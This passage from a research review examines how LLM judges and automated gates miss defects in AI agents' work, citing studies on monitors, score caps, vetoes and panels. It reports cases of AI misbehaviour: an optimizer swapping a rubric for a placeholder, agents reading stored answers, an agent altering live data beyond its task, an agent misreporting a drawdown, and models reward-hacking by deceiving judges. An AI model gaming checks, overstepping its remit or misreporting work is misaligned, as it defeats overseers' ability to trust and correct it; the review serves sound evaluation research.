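Zhang and colleagues also argue that the judge most often misses defects that can be seen only by comparing several turns. In one conversation, a customer asks what a flat white costs, how much caffeine it contains and whether it is stronger than a latte, then tells the agent to confirm the order. The confirmation has to match what the agent proposed three turns earlier. If the agent loses track of that proposal or changes the price without saying so, its last message may still look fine.

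In another case, the customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy, and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. The agent should check the cart for dairy first, but it doesn't. To notice this, a judge has to connect the allergy with items the customer added earlier.

The study rates seven types of defect by how well the judge catches them. An invented statistic and a reply in the wrong language, both visible in a single message, get "medium". Items that appear in the cart by mistake get "low", bypassed or blocked confirmations "very low", and lost references to an earlier proposal roughly "none". The order is plausible and fits the experiments in which judges had trouble combining distant parts of a record, but the study gives no counts for these ratings.

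The judge's notes also fit poorly with the ratings. According to the keyword search, 105 of the 125 notes concerned confirmations or other safeguards, which the study rates as almost undetectable by the judge. The ratings may describe what the system recorded as a failure rather than what the judge detected. If so, the study is good evidence that this system failed to record defects spanning several turns, but weak evidence that the judge couldn't detect them.

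The test program deliberately produced many difficult situations, such as cancellations and conflicting time slots. Zhang and colleagues expect the gate to catch a larger share of defects in ordinary traffic, where more of them are visible in one message. That might be true of the judge's scores, but the gate doesn't use them, so easier defects would not increase the share it catches.

### How much the human reviewers missed

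The count of 23 defects in the larger batch depends on one analyst's reading. In a later batch, a more elaborate review raised 147 suspected problems. A sceptical second check confirmed 85 of them and refuted 22. Zhang and colleagues write that they "prompted" this checker to refute each finding, which suggests that a language model did at least part of what they count as human review.

Two annotators also labeled 80 rounds independently, without seeing the judge's output. One found defects in 15 rounds and the other in 9, with 8 in common. They agreed on 72 of the 80 rounds (90%), but on only half of the 16 rounds in which at least one found a defect. Kappa was 0.61, with a confidence interval from 0.33 to 0.83.

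Raw agreement is as misleading here as in the earlier example of a judge that passes everything. Such a judge would have agreed with the second annotator on 71 of the 80 rounds (89%), almost exactly as often as the first annotator did.

At least one of the two annotators saw a defect in 20% of the sampled rounds, while the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 57% of the 220 rounds it judged. If the two sets of rounds are similar, most of the judge's notes must concern rounds in which neither annotator found a defect.

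Zhang and colleagues stress that careful people miss defects, and some of the notes may well describe problems that both annotators overlooked, but many could be false alarms. The study doesn't report a round-by-round comparison of the notes with the annotators' labels, which would help settle this. The answer matters because the obvious fix, a gate that acts on every note, would have blocked more than half of the conversations.

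The gate used none of the notes, so the wiring failure doesn't depend on how many were accurate. The evidence comes from one company, one agent and one judge, and it is unknown how common such gates are. A system whose gate uses the scores would fail in other ways.

### When software acts on every score

In other systems, software acts on the judge's scores automatically. *LLM-AS-A-JUDGE IS NOT AN ORACLE* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running loops that improve prompts without a person involved. One model rewrites the instructions of an agent or a judge, and the system tests the new version and keeps whichever version scores better. Most of the work was contract and compliance review, but in one of the ten test sets, a judge rated the quality of code in 54 repositories.

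Senior engineers had rated some of the repositories from 1 to 5, and the loop revised the judge's rubric to bring its ratings closer to theirs. In an early prototype, the optimizing model replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without any ratings, and the testing software filled in a 3 for every missing rating. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop adopted the placeholder.

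A judge that rates everything 3 can't tell good code from bad, but it had a lower average error than the original judge because the original judge mostly gave 4s and 5s, which were too high. Scores that are too high increase the average error even when they rank the code correctly.

The judges were repeatedly too generous. According to Wahi, they gave too much credit for tidy structure, familiar naming and descriptive comments, and too little weight to defects that a reader can find only by working out what the code will do when it runs. Such a judge may accurately describe dangerous code in its rationale and still score it too highly.

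Over six rounds, Wahi rewrote the judge's rubric to bring its ratings closer to the reference ratings, but the gains levelled off. The only reliable improvement came from constraining the order in which the judge wrote its output. Order can matter because a language model produces text from beginning to end. If it writes the score first, the reasons that follow can't influence that score and may only justify it.

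This result needs independent confirmation. Human engineers rated only 15 of the 54 repositories. The other 39 ratings came from a model tuned to match the engineers, with an average difference of 0.3 points, so most of the measured improvement is in agreement with another model. Wahi acknowledges this and calls it an example of the problem the paper warns about.

Even genuine human labels can cause harm if a system mishandles them. In the compliance work, reviewers decided whether each contract clause broke a rule, but the software that loaded their decisions reversed some of them. The optimizing model then deleted correct rules from its prompt to match the wrong labels. In another case, agents got a 100% pass rate by reading stored answers, while their true rate was 68%.

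Wahi's response is a system called PROCTOR, which divides the work so that no component can both propose a change and apply it. One model diagnoses failures, a second drafts a change to the prompt, and a third, the Teacher, grades the draft. None of them can open files or run tests. A separate coordinator does that, and it applies a change only if the draft passes a set of coded checks and the Teacher approves:

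M(p) ∧ T(p) = 1

Here p is the proposed change, M is 1 if it passes every coded check, and T is 1 if the Teacher approves. A failed check blocks the change even if the Teacher approves. After applying a change, the coordinator reruns the training cases and keeps the change only if the pass rate has not fallen. The test sets also include canary cases, which an agent can pass only by cheating, so a perfect score shows that the agent cheated.

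Coded checks have the final say in both PROCTOR and the ordering agent's gate. In PROCTOR, the model's objection can also block a change, but the ordering agent's gate discards it.

The coded checks still depend on model judgment more than they appear to. In the two test sets where agents edit or analyse contracts freely, a model judge decides whether each case passes. The rule that the pass rate must not fall therefore cannot detect a defect that the judge misses in both versions. The model that drafts changes also retains the objections to its earlier attempts, and Wahi warns that it may learn to satisfy the Teacher without fixing the fault.

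## Tests of ways to make judges detect more

A repair helps only if it addresses the stage where detection failed. The table lists the repairs that can address each of the four failures.

| Failure | Repairs that can reach it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The judge was not shown the defect | Letting the judge query files, databases or the web; running a program on the underlying data | The tools may not reach the decisive fact, or the judge may not look for it |
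| The judge did not notice it | Checking each step; extended reasoning; adding other judges | The judges may all miss the same faults |
| The judge noticed it but did not score it | Capping the judge's score at a program's score; a flag that overrides the total | The judge may not raise the flag, or may raise it on sound work |
| The judge scored it and nothing followed | A veto connected to the gate; blocking the tool call | Rules catch only what someone wrote down, and blocking can itself do harm |

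Step checking, source documents and coded rules all raised detection in the fault-planting experiments. Other studies have tested the remaining methods, mostly one at a time.

### Judges that gather their own evidence

In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) named the idea of using an agent as the judge. They gave three coding agents 55 small software tasks with 365 requirements in total. One task was to generate images at a set resolution, with the word "FUTURE" hidden in them, and save them in a particular folder. A judge that reads only the coding agent's closing message has to trust that the images exist, but an agent judge can find the folder and open the files before deciding.

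The agent judge agreed with the consensus of three human experts on about 90% of the requirements, compared with about 70% for an ordinary judge. The coding agents failed most of the requirements, so a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with the experts 63% of the time, averaged over the three agents, or 79% if a requirement counts as unmet whenever one of its prerequisites failed. The agent judge did better than this baseline under either count, while the ordinary judge did at most slightly better.

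The agent judge cost $30.58 for the whole set and took 118 minutes, while the ordinary judge cost $29.63 and took 11 minutes. The human experts needed 86.5 hours, including 28.5 hours to settle their disagreements. The agent judge's extra 107 minutes hardly matter for an overnight evaluation, but such a slowdown could make the method impractical for approving each action while an agent is working.

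In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the approach on a wider range of work, with 155 tasks and 516 trajectories from web research, file and database management, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, they repeated the agent's actions from a finished run in a fresh copy of the environment, to recreate the files, records or documents as the agent had left them. The judge could then choose tools to inspect them. For web research, it could search for evidence.

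Access to tools raised the average F1 score by 0.13, to 0.72. That is not far above what a judge could score by passing every run. If half of the runs succeeded and F1 treats success as the positive class, such a judge would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.67. The average also covers tasks with other success rates, so the comparison is rough. Because of the cost, Shi and colleagues used only two models as agent judges, GPT-5 mini with low reasoning effort and DeepSeek-V3.2. Stronger models may gain more.

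They also left out tasks whose evidence would change over time, such as shopping searches with changing prices. In ordinary use, a judge may evaluate the work after a price has changed or another user has edited the file. Even a preserved final state may not show what the agent did earlier, such as whether it checked eligibility before issuing a refund.

A judge may also examine the wrong evidence. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, the judge first reads the agent's reasoning and actions to select the steps most likely to contain evidence for each criterion. Its verdict matched the human verdict on 95 of 120 tasks, compared with 113 for a program that read the exact state of the application. The judge saw only a small part of the terminal and had to infer the rest, and some failed runs looked approximately correct on the screen.

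The gap was smaller for individual checklist items, where the judge agreed with people 92.2% of the time and the program agreed with them 97.3% of the time. One wrong item can change the verdict on a whole task, so small error rates on items add up. The judge also relies partly on the agent's reasoning to decide where to look for evidence, so it could be misled if the agent misreports its work.

You et al. add that a judge can retrieve weak evidence or misread a tool's output, and that the record of its checks can then make a wrong verdict look well supported. A file or web page may contain instructions meant to manipulate the judge. A judge that can run code may also change the environment it is supposed to inspect, so developers need to restrict what its tools can do.

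### Letting a program cap the score

When a program can check part of a criterion, developers can stop the judge from giving more credit than the program's result allows. Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FINCosmos*, used this rule to evaluate agents that design investment strategies for a simulated investor. The agent has to find out what the investor wants, collect its own data and run a backtest, which applies the strategy to past prices. Where a judge and a program both score the same aspect from 0 to 4, the final score is

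s = min(s_judge, s_program)

The final score is the lower of the judge's score and the program's, so a high score from one cannot make up for a low score from the other. Suppose the judge gives a report 4 for professionalism, but the program finds that only half of the performance figures come with an explanation of how the agent calculated them. If the program converts that share to a 2, the report gets a 2. If the judge gives 1 and the program gives 4, the report gets a 1.

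The cap alone would rarely block a bad report, because the capped score still goes into an average. FinCosmos gives equal weight to five categories. In a category with six scored aspects, losing two points on one aspect lowers the total by 5 × 2/6, or about 1.7 points out of 100. FinCosmos instead blocks bad reports with 15 vetoes, any one of which can reject the work. Programs check several of them, including whether the backtest used information from the future and whether the reported returns follow from the recorded trades.

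In 150 sessions with four agents and one model without tools, the simulated investor was satisfied with 35. The judge's vetoes alone would have let 17 of those through, but all 35 failed a program check. In one session, the agent said it had calculated from its own record of the portfolio's value that its strategy had never fallen more than 18.96% from its peak. The record showed a fall of 21.91%, which exceeded the investor's 20% limit.

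Two financial experts checked the judge's grades on four vetoes in 30 sessions. The judge agreed with them almost as closely (kappa 0.87) as they agreed with each other (0.93). Cao and colleagues conclude that the judge was reliable on what it read, but that the faults did not show in the conversation or the report. If so, a more attentive judge reading the same material would not have caught them.

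The gate accepted none of the 150 sessions, but that doesn't prove it is good, since a gate that rejects everything would get the same result. Nearly all the agents' sessions failed two strict completeness checks. Without those checks, the gate would have accepted two sessions in which the program partly rebuilt the returns and they did not match the report. Of the 35 sessions that satisfied the investor, 29 lacked either the trades or the prices, so the program rejected those because it could not verify the returns, not because it had shown them to be false. Agents hit the five-minute limit in 70% of their turns, which may explain some of the missing files.

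There is some evidence that sound work can pass. An agent that kept its memory between sessions and received feedback on its scores eventually passed every veto on all ten tasks, after a median of 34.5 sessions per task. But Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the programs cannot prove that every figure is real. Invented trades that agreed with the reported returns might pass the recalculation, and only a check on where the data came from could expose them.

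### Formal rules and a judge that disagreed with them

A program can also check the sequence of an agent's actions if someone specifies the required sequence precisely. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) write such rules in a form of temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen before or after something else. One example rule requires the agent to cite a source at some point after every search. For the support desk, a rule could forbid any refund before an eligibility check on the same order.

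The researchers compared one rule with a judge on 1,917 runs in which agents answered questions about public code repositories. The rule counts an answer as grounded if every name, file path and number in it appeared in something the agent's tools had returned. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, read the complete record of each run and decided whether the record supported every factual claim in the answer. It judged each run five times, and the researchers averaged its decisions.

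The rule and the judge agreed on 77.6% of the runs, but kappa was only 0.09. Both figures can be right because "not grounded" was by far the most common verdict. The rule counted 20.9% of the answers as grounded, and the judge 6.4%. Two unrelated sets of verdicts with those shares would agree on

0.209 × 0.064 + 0.791 × 0.936 = 0.754

of the runs. Kappa is therefore (0.776 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754), or about 0.09. The same figures imply roughly this overlap:

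| | Judge: grounded | Judge: not grounded |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: grounded | 2.5% | 18.4% |
| Rule: not grounded | 3.9% | 75.2% |

The overlap doesn't support Elkoussy and Perez's interpretation of the result, which is that the judge treated the rule's condition as necessary but not sufficient. If the judge had treated the condition as necessary, it would have accepted only answers that passed the rule, but fewer than half of the answers it accepted did.

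Without human labels, we can't tell which of the two was right more often. A known weakness of the rule is that it automatically passes an agent that refuses to answer, because a refusal mentions no names or numbers to check. The rule also looks only for matching text, so an answer that names a real function but describes it wrongly can pass.

The same rules can block a tool call before it runs. In a separate test on synthetic tasks, Elkoussy and Perez tried two versions of this with seven models. The milder version blocked the call and warned the agent, but let the call through if the agent repeated it unchanged. This raised compliance for five of the models, in one case from 0.60 to 0.87. The stricter version ended the run after three violations of the same rule. For three models, compliance was lower under the stricter version than under the milder one or with no blocking, because the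 agents could no longer recover from their mistakes.

Blocking has other limits. A program cannot enforce "the agent must eventually cite a source" partway through a run, because the agent still has time to comply. Stopping an agent halfway through a transaction may leave the accounts in a worse state than letting it finish. Experts also have to write the rules, and rules can be too strict. Mohammadi's rule requiring one exact order of steps rejected many acceptable runs when a model chose the steps.

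### A flag that sets the total to zero

When a judge recognises a serious fault but the rubric has no good place for it, a separate flag can keep the other scores from hiding it. Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026), in *The Confident Liar*, include one in a system where two models argue about the score an essay deserves. A judge rates each argument from 1 to 3 on following instructions, justifying claims and using evidence. It also raises a critical-issue flag if it finds a failure that invalidates the argument, such as invented evidence or a major contradiction. The total is

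Q = 0 if the judge raises the flag; otherwise Q = s_instruction + s_justification + s_evidence

A well-organised argument that relies on an invented quotation might score 3, 3 and 1, for a total of 7 out of 9. That could easily pass a gate, but the flag reduces it to 0. In the trading example, a judge that noticed the reversed order could reject the run in the same way, even if the rubric covered only clarity and evidence.

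The judge still has to notice the fault and consider it critical. Some of Ghafouri's judges wrote that a reported value contradicted the record and then called the run safe, so they might also have left the flag unset. A mistaken flag also cancels every other score.

Keramati and colleagues tested whether the arguing model's confidence in the words it wrote could predict the judge's flags. For the model that argued for a score, the best measure of confidence separated flagged from unflagged arguments with an AUROC of 0.804, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the model that criticised the argument, the AUROC was 0.634. The paper does not test how much the override improves detection, and it reports no comparison of the flags with human labels. A signal like this might help developers choose which cases to review, but it predicts the judge's flags, which may not match the actual defects.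 The results are preliminary and cover only essay scoring, with one small model writing and another judging.

### Extended reasoning and stricter judges

Developers can also let a judge reason for longer before it answers. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) tested this with 16 models and 2,904 trajectories. An editing model inserted failures, including exposed passwords, ignored instructions and unauthorised deletions, into real coding sessions. The judges scored the severity of each case from 1 to 10. They received the whole trajectory and the type of failure to look for, but not its location or intended severity.

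Apollo measured how closely each judge's ranking of the trajectories matched a reference ranking, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. Extended reasoning raised the correlation by 0.06 to 0.09 for small models but hardly changed it for the strongest ones, such as Claude Opus 4.8, which gained 0.012. One likely reason is that all the judges had to write a structured rationale anyway. They usually gave the score 60% to 80% of the way through their answers, so even without extended reasoning they wrote reasons before scores, an order that Wahi had found helpful.

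The reference scores came from a more elaborate group of models that knew what the editing model had inserted. Apollo's staff agreed with these scores in 99 of the 100 cases they reviewed by hand, but the results still measure agreement with other models. A judge can also rank cases well but consistently score them too low to trigger an alert.

In one case, an agent was supposed to fix a bug and write tests, but it ran a full production pipeline and made changes to live data that were hard to reverse. The reference score was 8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the violation but gave it only a 2, because the fix was correct and the pipeline had finished without errors. The judge needed a clearer rule for how much a harmless result should excuse an unauthorised action, rather than more help noticing the fault.

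GPT-5.5 came closer, giving the serious case a 7, but it also gave a 7 to a case with a reference score of 2, in which an agent had saved a website token that was public by design. With an alert threshold of 7, GPT-5.5 would have caught the serious case and raised a false alarm on the minor one. Apollo's data contain only sessions with inserted failures, so they can't be used to measure how often the judges would object to untouched sessions. Cao and colleagues cite a separate finance test in which model auditors flagged clean backtests as rigged.

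### Panels and shared errors

Apollo Research found that averaging the scores of different models worked better than averaging repeated scores from one model. The best single judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had a correlation of 0.90 with the reference. Adding GPT-5.5 raised it to 0.91, and adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.92. These small gains are probably overestimated, because Apollo chose the best combinations using the same data it used to report their scores. The three-model panel cost $0.89 per trajectory, compared with $0.42 for Opus alone.

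Asking one model repeatedly cancels its random variation but not its consistent errors. Different models help more if they make different mistakes. Suppose each judge's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The average of m judges then has an error variance of

σ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

If the judges' errors are independent, ρ is 0 and three judges cut the variance to a third, which reduces the typical error by 42%. The highest correlation Apollo found between two models' errors was 0.78, between two Claude models. At that level, three judges reduce the typical error by only 8%, and even an unlimited number would reduce it by at most 12%. Some of the measured correlation may come from mistakes in the reference scores, which would shift every judge's apparent error in the same direction. Still, all of Apollo's best panels combined models from different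 companies.

The formula also leaves out any bias that all the judges share. Apollo reports seven judges' scores for the production pipeline. They range from 2 to 7, so no average could reach the reference score of 8. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it 5, 7 and 6, for an average of 6. With an alert threshold of 7, GPT-5.5 used by itself would have raised an alert, but the three-judge panel would not have.

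Voting has the same limit. Suppose three judges each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, a majority vote misses 10.4%. Now suppose that none of the three can detect 15% of faults, perhaps because the evidence is not in the record, and that their remaining misses are independent. Each judge still misses 20% overall, but the majority now misses 15.8%, and adding more judges of the same kind cannot bring that below 15%. Rejecting a run whenever any judge flags it would not catch those faults either, and if each judge independently flags 5% of sound runs, it would raise the false alarm rate from 5% to 14%.

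## What missed defects do to decisions that rest on a judge

Developers use a judge's verdicts to report how often an agent fails, block bad runs, choose between agents and train new ones. Missed defects affect each use differently, so a judge that misses most defects can still be useful for one decision and badly misleading for another.

### Reporting a defect rate

Suppose a judge flags 4% of an agent's runs. This apparent rate mixes defective runs that the judge caught with sound runs that it flagged by mistake. If d is the true share of defective runs, R is the judge's recall and S is its specificity, then

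apparent rate = R × d + (1 − S) × (1 − d)

Solving for d gives

d = (apparent rate + S − 1) / (R + S − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges in the same way, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval.

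The judge of the food and drink ordering agent had an estimated recall of 22%. With that recall and 40 flags in 1,000 runs, the corrected rate depends heavily on specificity:

| Specificity | Defective runs caught | False alarms | Defective runs in total | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 0 | 182 | 18% |
| 99% | 31 | 9 | 143 | 14% |
| 97% | 12 | 28 | 53 | 5% |
| 96% | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0% |

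A difference of four percentage points in specificity changes the estimate from 18% to zero, and measuring specificity that precisely takes many clean runs. Mohammadi's step judge raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs, but its true specificity could still be as low as 96.4%.

The recall figure is even less certain. Its 95% interval runs from 6% to 55%, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 63%, assuming perfect specificity. Zhang and colleagues also note that they measured recall over recurring patterns, while the formula needs recall over the same units as the apparent rate. They therefore treat their corrections as rough illustrations.

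The denominator, R + S − 1, is Youden's J. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when J is small. In the 97% row, J is 0.19, so an error of one point in the apparent rate moves the corrected rate by more than five points. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) included the uncertainty in all three inputs in the interval for a corrected difference between two experimental conditions. The interval included zero, so the correction couldn't support a headline claim.

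When the apparent rate is zero, the numerator is S − 1, which is zero for a judge that never raises a false alarm and negative for any other. A defect rate can't be negative, so analysts replace negative results with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this whenever the apparent rate is below its classifier's 3.2% false-alarm rate. A zero produced this way means only that there were no more flags than false alarms alone would have produced.

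The ordering agent's gate is a worse case because it never reads the quality scores. For quality defects, its recall is therefore 0 and its specificity is 1, so the formula gives 0/0. No multiplier could have recovered the defects that human review confirmed.

### When the agent changes and the judge does not

A team might measure its judge's recall and specificity once and reuse them for every later version of the agent. This works only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistake on each version.

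Suppose 30% of runs are defective in both the old and the new version, and the judge falsely flags 20% of sound runs in both. It catches 60% of the old version's defects but only 50% of the new version's, perhaps because they are better hidden. The apparent rates are then 32% and 29%, a false improvement of three points. Correcting the new figure with the old calibration gives

(0.29 − 0.20) / (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.225

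or 22.5%. The false improvement has grown from 3 points to 7.5, because the correction divides it by the old J of 0.4.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) measured how much this matters for coding agents. The main data come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real problems in open-source projects and each fix is checked with the project's own tests. Three judges graded the work of 35 agents on 250 problems. The judges saw each problem's description and the agent's patch (its change to the code), but not the tests.

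For the median agent, the judges GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash each accepted about 66% of the patches that failed the tests, and GPT-6 Sol accepted 40%. These rates varied widely between agents. GPT-6 Sol accepted 2% of one agent's failed patches and 69% of another's.

Judges were more likely to accept failed patches from stronger agents. When Li compared failed patches for the same problem, the judges accepted those from the better half of the agents 21 to 26 points more often than those from the worse half. The pattern appeared again on the same problems in eight configurations of OpenHands, a different framework for coding agents. This is an association, and its cause is unclear. On SWE-bench, the judges were fooled less often on problems that other agents can solve, whereas we would expect the opposite if the reason were that strong agents produce near misses.

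Li then compared 20 pairs of successive versions, using each of the three judges. Differences estimated from the judges' raw verdicts were off by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the new version's score with the old version's calibration raised that error to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. Part of the increase is sampling noise, which the correction magnifies. But in simulations of judges whose error rates did not depend on the agent, the correction multiplied the error by only about 1.7, compared with 5.2 in the real data.

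The damage depends on the judge. Claude Opus 5.5 graded only part of the set because of an outage, and on that part the old calibration raised its error from 3.5 points to 5.2. Regularly rescoring a fixed set of labelled runs would not have revealed the problem for any of the judges, because rescoring detects changes in the judge, and here the agent had changed.

### Blocking bad runs

A gate that blocks runs needs high precision, the share of blocked runs that are faulty. In Mohammadi's experiment, three quarters of the runs were faulty by design, but an agent in ordinary use may fail far less often, which would lower precision. The table applies the support-desk judges' error rates to 1,000 runs, 50 of them faulty.

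| Judge and source of its error rates | Faulty runs blocked | Faulty runs passed | Sound runs blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only judge, planted faults | 31 | 19 | 314 | 9% |
| Step judge, planted faults | 43 | 7 | 0 | 100% |
| Step judge, highest plausible false-alarm rate | 43 | 7 | 34 | 55% |
| Step judge, the model-driven agent's own faults | 23 | 27 | 81 | 22% |

The outcome-only judge blocks ten sound runs for every faulty one it stops. That is worthwhile only if letting a faulty run through does more than ten times as much harm as blocking a sound one, which could be so for a large payment but probably not for a routine reply. The judge still does better than chance, since blocking the same number of runs at random would stop only about 17 of the faulty ones.

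The step judge's two middle rows differ only in the false-alarm rate they assume, based on 100 clean runs with no false alarms. At the observed rate of zero, every blocked run is faulty, but at the top of the 95% interval for that rate, nearly half of the blocked runs are sound. A developer who had tested a judge on 100 clean runs therefore couldn't tell whether its alarms would be reliable.

The last row is a rough estimate, because it rests on only 13 naturally faulty runs and some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct. Still, it suggests that most of the runs blocked in practice could be sound, even with a gate that had perfect precision in a planted-fault test.

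Every judge in the table lowers the share of faulty runs among those that pass. The outcome-only judge reduces it from 5% to about 3%, and the step judge on planted faults reduces it to under 1%. At either rate, a pass would not justify calling an individual run safe.

### Choosing between agents

A judge that misses many defects can still rank two agents correctly. If its recall and false-alarm rate are the same for both, the difference it reports is the true difference multiplied by J, so the gap shrinks but the better agent stays ahead on average.

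If a judge's recall differs between two agents, it can reverse their ranking. Suppose 20% of agent A's runs and 30% of agent B's are defective, and the judge never raises a false alarm. If it catches 70% of A's defects and 40% of B's, it flags 14% of A's runs and 12% of B's, so B looks better even though it is worse. When the true defect rates are closer, a smaller difference in recall is enough to reverse the ranking. With true rates of 10% for A and 12% for B, a judge that catches 60% of A's defects reverses the ranking if it catches less than 50% of B's.

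*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tested 25 configurations of customer-service agents on a benchmark that mainly checks whether the agent left the shop's or airline's database in the correct state. The ranking from the main judge, Claude Opus 4.8, correlated at 0.94 with the benchmark's ranking. But when two agents' success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, the judge preferred the one with the lower rate in 31% of pairs, compared with under 1% of the other pairs. The 95% interval for close pairs runs from 12% to 50%, the rate expected from choosing at random. Some of these disagreements may come from the benchmark, whose own results are noisy at such small differences.

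A developer deciding whether to release an update is usually comparing two versions of similar quality. In Li's 60 comparisons of coding agents, the judges declared a clear improvement eight times when the tests had found no clear difference, and missed three improvements that the tests had confirmed. In one case, a change to Claude Sonnet 4.5's settings and software lowered the share of problems solved by 0.4 points, well within the noise, but GPT-5 mini estimated a gain of 8.0 points and GPT-6 Sol estimated 9.6. No judge confidently preferred a version that the tests had shown to be clearly worse, but the data couldn't have produced that error because none of the 20 updates was clearly worse.

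A confident reversal did occur on τ-bench, an older customer-service benchmark. According to the benchmark's database check, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 71% of attempts at the shop tasks and GPT-4o in 62%. Verdicts from the judge, GPT-6 Sol, put GPT-4o ahead by 17.8 points, with an interval from 11.8 to 24.1. Across the shop and airline tasks, the judge rejected 350 of Claude's roughly 390 successful conversations and 236 of GPT-4o's roughly 350.

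Li traced part of this difference to a rule in the benchmark's written policy that forbids the agent from calling a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, about seven times in each successful shop conversation, and GPT-4o broke it much less often. The database check doesn't test for this. The judge cited the rule in 32% of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's. The judge may therefore have been applying the policy correctly, as it would be if it rejected a proper refund because the agent skipped the eligibility check. Whether these rejections are errors depends on whether the developer wants to measure results or compliance, which the developer has to decide before calibrating the judge.

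The choice of reference can also change which agent ranks first on AGENTRewardBench, the collection of web-agent runs. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) reports that Claude ranks first under the expert labels, while GPT-4o ranks first under GPT-4o mini's verdicts. This reversal is weak evidence against the judge, because in Li's analysis of the same benchmark, the two agents' success rates under the expert labels were only 1.7 points apart.

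A safer method is to check a random sample of tasks for both versions and use the judge's verdicts only to sharpen the estimate:

estimated difference = D + λ × (J_all − J_sample)

D is the true difference between the versions on the sampled tasks. J_all and J_sample are the differences according to the judge on all tasks and on the sampled tasks. The weight λ determines how much the judge's scores affect the result. Because the sample is random, J_all and J_sample are equal on average, so for any fixed λ, a biased judge does not bias the result.

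The judge helps only slightly. With 80 tasks checked, the 95% interval on SWE-bench was 14.9 points wide without the judge and 14.2 with it. Two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so comparing them depends on the few tasks where their results differ, and the judge helps only if it is right about those. Li estimates that detecting a five-point difference in a pool of 300 tasks would take about 217 checked tasks without a judge and 202 with a fairly good one.

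### Picking the best of several attempts

Developers also use judges to choose the best of several attempts at one task. If the judge misses a defect in one attempt, it may give that attempt the same score as a sound one, and the choice between them is then random.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested this on chat answers, with four candidates for each of 5,000 prompts. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would accept. But choosing the answer it scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. Much of the correlation came from agreement about which prompts tended to get good answers, and that doesn't help to choose between answers to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and GPT-5 gave identical scores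 to two thirds of the pairs of answers.

Asking the judge to compare two answers side by side, instead of scoring each separately, raised the captured improvement from 21% to 61% on a set of 7,000 pairs. The set included 500 pairs with a deliberately bad answer, which made the task easier for both methods. The result still suggests that the judge could often detect a difference that its separate scores had not reflected.

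Replacing the judge can create new ties. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of three open models score research proposals. After an update from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2, 93% of the proposals got the same score, and 59% of the top 30% changed. The new version still listed defects, with more for flawed proposals than for sound ones, so the failure was in the scoring. The same update did not have this effect when the models scored code reviews, and the two other model families showed smaller changes. Teams therefore have to test a new judge on their own kind of work before relying on its scores.

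### Training on a judge's scores

When a judge's scores are used to train a model, a defect the judge misses can become more common. Group relative policy optimisation, a widely used training method, has a model attempt the same task several times and makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose three attempts at a refund include the eligibility check and score 4, while a fourth skips it, writes a warmer reply and scores 5. Only the fourth is above the average of 4.25, so training favours skipping the check.

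If the judge gives all four attempts the same score, the score has no effect on which attempts the training favours. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves this for a reward that combines a judge's score with a test of whether the answer works; in that case, only the test distinguishes the attempts.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when training continues for a long time. They treated a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference judge and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores. Some smaller judges reasoned before scoring, and others scored directly. The researchers then used the smaller judges to train three chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

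Most of the chat models trained against judges that scored directly eventually earned the highest possible score from their training judge, while their scores from the reference judge rose at first and then fell. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the model improves its score without improving the work. Larger judges delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it.

Agreement with the reference judge did not predict this outcome. A direct-scoring judge with 14 billion parameters had an agreement of 0.88, and a reasoning judge with 4 billion had 0.86, but only the models trained against the reasoning judge earned high scores from the reference judge.

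Those high scores were misleading too. The researchers read 100 outputs from one of these models and found that it had not done what users asked and had earned its scores by deceiving the judge. They rewrote the reference judge's instructions to target the problem, but it still failed to notice. On a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as judge, the same model won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Checking one model judge with another would therefore have seemed to confirm the improvement.

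The experiment covers only small models and single written answers, which a program can't easily check. It doesn't show how often the same thing would happen with an agent whose actions leave a record. Li also cites work by Wen and colleagues (2025) showing that training a model on human feedback can make human evaluators, too, accept more wrong outputs.

### No defect found and no defect present

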